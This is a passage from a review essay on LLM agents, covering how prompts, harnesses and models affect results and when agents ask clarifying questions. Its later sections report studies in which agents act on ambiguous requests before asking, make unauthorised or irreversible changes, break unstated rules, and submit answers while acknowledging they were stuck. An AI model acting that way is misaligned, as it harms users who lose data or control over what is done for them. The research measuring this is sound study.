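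But the 0.9-point gap is between OpenHands and a different framework, Sonar. Other pairs of frameworks in the same results show larger gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76.8% in a framework from EPAM, ten points more than in SWE-agent, and the open model Kimi K2 solved 65.4% in one framework and 53.4% in another. The trend suggests an answer but doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because switching frameworks changes the tools as well as the prompt, and the teams submitted their results at different times.

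Agents that read more code before their first edit tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). Claude 3 Opus typically started editing immediately, however complicated the bug was, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands spent about nine steps looking around first. This behavior varied far more between agents than between tasks, which suggests that an agent's opening plan depends more on its design than on the request.

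### When the prompt supplies facts

Wiedmann and colleagues come much closer to testing the view that instructions matter more than the model. Their agents had to find and use specialist models, each trained for a single scientific job. Three of the four main tasks were estimating galaxies' redshift, and so their distance, from images, identifying stretches of DNA called promoters, and predicting how RNA folds. The specialist is much better than the agent's own language model on each of these three tasks.

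The researchers varied five design choices:

- information, from nothing beyond the task description, to the specialist's name, to directions for running it, to a full recipe for the task;
- reasoning, from none, to reasoning that the agent discards after each step, to reasoning that it keeps;
- verification, from no request to an instruction not to submit without convincing evidence;
- time limit, at 5, 10 or 20 minutes;
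- model, using three sizes of Qwen3.5 with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters.

They tested every combination, which makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 settings, and ran each setting five times on each task. Their score is the share of the gap between the language model and the specialist that the agent closed:

gap closed = (agent's score − language model's score) / (specialist's score − language model's score)

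On RNA folding, the language model alone scored 0 and the specialist scored 0.735, so an agent that scored 0.628 closed about 85% of the gap between them.

For each design choice, the table gives the difference between its best and worst average results, divided by the typical spread among repeated runs of one setting.

| Design choice | DNA promoters | Galaxy distances | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
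| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Verification | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information came first on all three tasks, and model came second on average. Information still came first on each task in at least 99% of 1,000 resamples of the runs.

The two kinds of advice about method, reasoning and verification, had small effects, which agrees with the results of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. Facts about the task changed the results a lot in the one experiment that varied them, while advice about how to think changed them much less in both experiments. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) is consistent with this. It attributes 45% of the explained variation to the model and less than 2% to the harness and the wordiness of tool descriptions combined, and a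 wordier description need not contain more facts.

On the galaxy task, agents without the recipe had negative average scores, which is worse than guessing the average distance every time. With the recipe, every run that finished matched the specialist. Naming the specialist or explaining how to load it barely helped. But a recipe is largely a plan that somebody else has written, so part of the information effect that Wiedmann and colleagues measured is the benefit of not having to plan.

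The ranking also changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Qwen. The time limit came first on all three tasks and information second, so a developer who had tuned an agent for Qwen would have had the wrong priorities for Claude.

### Why the ranking depends on the sample

No experiment can measure how much the model matters in general, because the answer depends on which models are tested. For example, if Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had tested only their two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the table of offline results would show an average difference of 9 points between models, while the strategies, averaged over those two models, would range from 38.8% to 70.0%, a difference of 31 points.

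| Source of variation | All four models | GPT-4o and Flash only |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 83% | 13% |
| Prompting strategy | 10% | 83% |
| Pairing and chance | 7% | 4% |

The conclusion reverses even though the results are the same. Excluding Tree of Thoughts, the worst strategy, would not restore the original conclusion, because the remaining strategies still differ by up to 19 points, while the two models differ by 9.

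Published comparisons of models and harnesses differ for much the same reason. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers eight models, from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that the range across models is 5.2 times the range across harnesses. The top and bottom models are 0.395 apart, so the range across harnesses is roughly 0.08. But four of the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, are within 0.05 of one another, so the harness could easily matter more to someone choosing among those four.

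*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) instead reports that the harness explains more of the variation than the model does. The models it compared were closely matched, and swapping one for another changed scores by only 2.5 to 5 points.

The range of prompts matters just as much. An experimenter who compares six sensible prompts will find a smaller effect of the prompt than one who includes a prompt that omits a crucial fact, as Wiedmann and colleagues did. They also tested only three sizes of a single recent model family, a narrower range than Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5.

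Leaderboards also make it hard to separate the effects of model and harness, because most teams submit only a few combinations. If a harness has run with only one model, nobody can tell which of the two produced the result. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 53% of the variation among 166 coding-agent submissions to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to particular pairings. When the analysis included only models run in at least two harnesses and harnesses run with at least two models, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%.

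These methods also explain only the differences between agents, so they miss the errors that all agents share. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 bugs with short, apparently easy fixes that none of the 19 agents solved. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they misjudged where or how broadly to fix the problem, often treating a symptom. In an astronomy quiz that Wiedmann and colleagues added to their tests, the specialist scored 67% and the language model 97%. The right plan was to ignore the specialist, but the agents used it in 99.8% of runs. A planning error this common contributes almost nothing to the variation, however serious it is.

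### Whether better models need less prompting

The stronger model in each family gained more from the chain-of-thought prompt. The prompt added 20 points for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini. It added 17.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash but slightly lowered Flash-Lite's score. These results conflict with the claim that prompts matter less for stronger models.

Part of the conflict comes from the scale used to measure the gains. Chain of thought multiplied GPT-4o mini's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7 and GPT-4o's by about 2.5, so the weaker GPT model gained slightly more on this scale. The Gemini models still differ, though Flash-Lite's loss is one task out of 40.

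The benefit may instead rise with a model's ability and then fall. Asking a model to reason step by step helps little if it gets most of the steps wrong. It helps more if the model can do the steps but doesn't usually write them out, and it becomes redundant once the model has been trained to write them out by default. GPT-4o would be near the peak, and today's reasoning models well past it. Anthropic recommends extended thinking over its "think" tool, which fits this account. But the account applies only to prompts that give advice about method, not to those that supply missing facts.

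Evidence about harnesses is similarly mixed. In *Lita*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared simple and elaborate coding agents and proposed an "Agent Complexity Law", under which the performance gap between them shrinks towards zero as models improve. The table compares OpenHands with their simplest agent, which is terminal-only, on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | OpenHands | Terminal only | Gap in points | Gap relative to OpenHands |
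|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.0% | 11.8% | 10.2 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6% | 19.6% | 29.0 | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 48.6% | 9.4 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 55.2% | 12.6 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 57.8% | 10.2 | 15% |

The relative gap is much smaller for the Claude models than for the GPT models, which supports the law, but it doesn't keep shrinking among the Claude models. Measured in points, the gap is the same for the weakest model as for the strongest. Dai and colleagues point out that some of OpenHands' advantage may come from hints about SWE-bench in its prompt.

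Their results on another test suggest that final scores can hide differences in how well agents start. Claude Sonnet 4 with Lita solved 97.8% of programming exercises in several languages when it had 50 turns, but it had passed only 13.9% by its second test run, compared with 56.4% for Aider, a program with a fixed workflow. An agent may run tests early simply to explore, so this is an imperfect measure of its first plan. But Dai and colleagues also describe cases in which Claude 4 models failed at the first step while a guided workflow succeeded.

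The choice of measure alone can change the answer. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a pass mark of 0.8, stronger models varied much less across harnesses (correlation of −0.73). When only a perfect score counted as a pass, the relationship disappeared (+0.16).

The effect of the prompt also depends on how difficult the test is. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three harnesses across five models, and its prediction that better models would be less sensitive to the harness was wrong. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions. A model that already solves nearly everything on an easy test has little room to improve, so it can look insensitive to prompting there and sensitive on a harder test.

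### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would vary the facts and the advice about method separately. Each task would have four prompts: one with neither, one with only the necessary facts, one with only the advice, and one with both. A fifth prompt could add irrelevant text of the same length to check whether length alone matters. The facts should be things like a retention rule or the free space on a second machine, not instructions that give away the plan.

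The models should span several generations from at least two companies and be tested with reasoning on and off where possible. The harness and tools should stay the same throughout. Each agent would write its goal and plan before its first tool call, and a validator with the complete rules would check the plan. This would separate planning from execution, which the coding and science experiments did not do.

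The main result would be how much each addition to the prompt helps each model. If advice stops helping reasoning models but facts still help, then better models can replace the advice but not the facts. If both help less, then the view that the model matters more holds for facts as well as advice. The researchers should report gains in both points and odds, and include tasks hard enough that the best models still fail many.

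The experiment would also have to be much larger than the one with 40 solvable tasks. Suppose an addition to the prompt turns 20% of tasks from failures into successes and 10% from successes into failures. Researchers would need about 230 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this net gain of 10 percentage points in a single comparison. They would need about twice as many to detect a 10-point difference between two models' gains.

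Repeated runs are just as necessary, because in the main experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others in 42% of settings. They recommend about five runs per setting. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) suggests comparing the effect of any change with the effect of rerunning the same agent unchanged.

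## Whether a stronger model can supply a goal that was never stated

Better models seem to need less advice about how to plan, but they may still need to be told the goal and the rules. Optimists expect a strong enough model to infer what people mean, as a good assistant learns to do. Sceptics reply that if a goal or rule is missing from the model's input, somebody has to write it down or the agent has to ask.

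### The same words with different aims

Suppose managers at two companies each ask an agent to "show churned users". One wants the customers who have cancelled, and the other wants those who have not logged in for 30 days. If the agent receives exactly the same text and files from both, even the most capable model has no basis for treating the requests differently, and any single list will be wrong for one of the managers.

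The argument also puts a limit on guessing. Let x be everything the agent has received and g a goal the user might have. If each plan serves only one goal, an agent that doesn't ask can be right at most

max_g P(g | x)

of the time, which is the probability of the likeliest goal. If 60% of the people who would send this request mean cancelled customers, the best possible guess is right 60% of the time. A weak model may do worse by choosing an unusual meaning. A stronger model can reach 60%, but it needs more information to do better.

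An agent can often get that information without asking anyone. One of the companies may have an old report that defines churn as cancellation, and a stronger model is more likely to look for it and understand it. Some plans also serve both users, such as returning two labelled lists, but no similar compromise exists when the choice is whether to delete a file.

How much a stronger model can infer therefore depends on how often the missing information can be found or guessed. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could at least partly do. Agents attempted 233 versions of 13 office tasks, each several times. They reliably worked out what was missing in 15 versions, succeeded some of the time in 54, and always failed in 146. The other 18 had turned into different but valid tasks. The researchers favoured deletions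 that looked important and hard to guess, so agents can probably fill more of the gaps in ordinary requests.

Missing background knowledge was much easier for Claude Opus 4.5 to infer than a missing constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit. On a set of tool-use tasks that the model could always do with full instructions, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 92% of the tasks missing background knowledge and 37% of those missing a constraint.

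### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about every uncertainty would take up more of the user's time than it saved. A simple rule is to compare the cost of a question with the average cost of guessing. If p is the probability that the guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

For example, if a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess wastes 50 minutes, guessing wastes 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes on average. Asking a two-minute question would therefore save time, as it would at any chance of error above 2/50, or 4%.

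| Decision | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost if wrong | Average cost of guessing | Ask a two-minute question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which definition of churn to use in a long report | 20% | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Which colour to use in a chart | 20% | 1 minute | 12 seconds | No |
| Whether to delete old records | 1% | 100 hours | 1 hour | Yes |

The agent should ask only about the records, even though it is much less likely to be wrong about them than about the chart. If the records could never be recovered, it should ask even when it is almost certain it is right.

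An agent can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess, for example by drafting an email instead of sending it. Or it can state its assumption and continue, so that the user can correct it later. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, treats stating an assumption as a separate response from asking a question or showing no awareness of the gap in the request.

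The rule assumes that the user's answer resolves the uncertainty. If the answer has only a 50% chance of doing so, asking saves an average of five minutes in the first example instead of ten. The downsides of asking also vary. Pu and colleagues include the interruption, the delay before the user replies, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much.

The hardest part is estimating p. If an agent puts its chance of error at 1% when it is 20%, it will calculate that guessing loses 30 seconds on average and won't ask. If it hasn't noticed that "churned" has two meanings, it won't consider asking. A better model could be much better at both estimating p and noticing the ambiguity, even if it can't work out which meaning the user intended.

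### Acting before asking

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models as office assistants with email, calendar and support-ticket tools. The system prompt told every model to ask a short question instead of guessing if a request was ambiguous. The request was ambiguous in 45 of the 201 tasks. In one of these, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The models received the contents of the mailbox at the start, so they didn't have to search for the second email.

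A program counted a violation if the model changed anything, for instance by forwarding one of the emails, before it asked.

| Model | Ambiguous tasks on which it acted first |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.7% |
| GLM-5 | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.9% |
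| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.2% |
| All models | 38.8% |

Even the best model acted first on nine of the 45 tasks, despite the instruction. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences, such as the three-task gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, may be due to chance.

The models did much better when the possible targets were isolated items. They acted before asking in 11% of those cases, compared with 76% when the targets belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting. Some of the violations are open to dispute. Three people judged a sample of the tasks and reached a clear majority on 13 of the supposedly ambiguous ones. In ten of those, the majority said a question was necessary.

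The study also estimated how often models asked unnecessary questions on clear tasks. The rate ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the model that guessed least. Gemini 3.1 Pro may guess less partly because it tends to ask more in general, although it still distinguished ambiguous tasks from clear ones fairly well.

By the rule above, agents should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm, but Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* that they hardly do. The researchers wrote 2,208 instructions for administering software, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly each instruction identified its target and whether a mistake would stay contained or would spread to shared systems and be impossible to undo. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained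 and in 64.0% when it wouldn't.

These actions were far more dangerous when the target was unclear. Agents did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instructions named the exact target, but only 8.6% of the time when the target was vaguest. The agents ran without human approval and used fairly small or older models, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current models.

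### Noticing that something is missing

In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the 12 models rejected 60% to 80% of the impossible tasks with contradictory constraints, but only 6% to 65% of those with essential information missing. The table compares six models' results with the whole-plan scores given earlier.

| Model | Whole plans correct | Contradictions rejected | Missing information rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
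| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 80% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 65% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 72% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 77% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 78% | 39% |

Models that plan better don't necessarily notice missing information better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct plans more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but were much worse at noticing missing information. GPT-4o noticed it about as well as GPT-5, although its plans were far worse. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two abilities is about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models.

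A contradiction is easier to find than missing information because both halves are in the text. To notice missing information, a model has to work out what the task requires and then realise that part of it isn't there. According to the benchmark paper, models often invent the missing part instead. A general tendency to attempt every task may also contribute. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, models rarely recognised impossible tasks even though the descriptions were complete.

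Newer models have the same difficulty. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses. Each of its 48 tasks had seven versions. One was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. To succeed, an agent had to do the intended work and obey all the intended rules, including any it hadn't been told about. With complete information, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

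| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with complete instructions, but every one of those runs broke a rule. That result depends partly on the test's design, which gave agents tools that could break the unstated rules, but the delete command on a real server can also break such rules.

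The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth, on average, when something was unclear. The agents received no replies to their questions, which could have penalised models that asked more. To estimate the effect of replies, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked a question with that system's average on complete tasks, and the order of the models stayed the same.

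By this estimate, replies to the agents' questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Agents seldom asked about constraints, presumably because a task that omits a prohibition still looks complete, unlike one that omits its goal. Developers therefore have an especially strong reason to write down their constraints.

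### Missed questions and needless ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of mistake in coding agents. Each agent received a bug report either in full or as a summary with much of the detail removed. Ideally, it would ask questions only when it received a summary. A neutral prompt told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong prompt told it that asking was critical to success.

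| Model | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Missed questions, neutral prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt | Missed questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

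With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask fewer of the necessary questions and also asked fewer needless ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama also missed fewer necessary questions but asked many more needless ones, while DeepSeek asked fewer questions than before. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, although it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing bugs.

In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask questions about the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. The simulated user could also reveal which files needed changing, so its replies sometimes included information that was not in the full reports.

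Some gaps in a request become visible only after the work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five such gaps. It includes only tasks that models almost never passed without help, so the results don't show how often real requests have such gaps. Agents could question a simulated expert, which answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps. The table shows results for the database tasks. A pass means at least one success in three attempts.

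| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

Pass rates fall so steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. The model also often failed to act on what it had noticed. In 45% of one group of failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

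The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.6 with only the task description and the expert, without access to the database. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before its first tool call would therefore miss most gaps of this kind. A better plan is to inspect the database, ask about anything unclear, and then write the query.

Asking more often doesn't always help. In the tool-use tasks that Pu and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but being able to ask raised both models' success rates by 32 points. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software tasks, likewise warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result.

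### Changing how agents ask

Both instructions and training can change how often a model asks questions. Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's system prompt. The model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was sitting there waiting to answer them, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Its average score for partial progress was 39.3% without questions, and rose by 25.6 points with the first note and 16.7 with the second.

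A stricter prompt can also prevent unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested one that told agents to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the organisation or changing anything the user hadn't named. In three models, it cut the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

How often an agent asks questions also depends on the harness. Ji and colleagues found that the model Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering a dedicated tool for it, though they didn't test this. The differences between models were larger. In OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 1.7%. In *AM-Bench*, however, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between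 models, mostly because agents asked far more in one harness than in the other three.

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, it asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more often. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it apparently learned something general about when to ask.

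Two other projects report similar gains on simpler tests. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. They rewarded a small model for questions whose answers made the correct final answer more probable, and it outperformed larger systems. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked a clarifying question for 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly judged whether a question was necessary for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

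In these experiments, the trained models got the missing facts by asking for them, which supports the sceptics. But the simulated users knew the answers and replied at once. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which coding agents question a simulated client, has a supervising agent check each reply for accuracy before the coding agent sees it. Real users may reply hours later or give a wrong answer. A manager may never have decided what "churned" means, in which case asking is useful because it prompts a decision that no model could have inferred.
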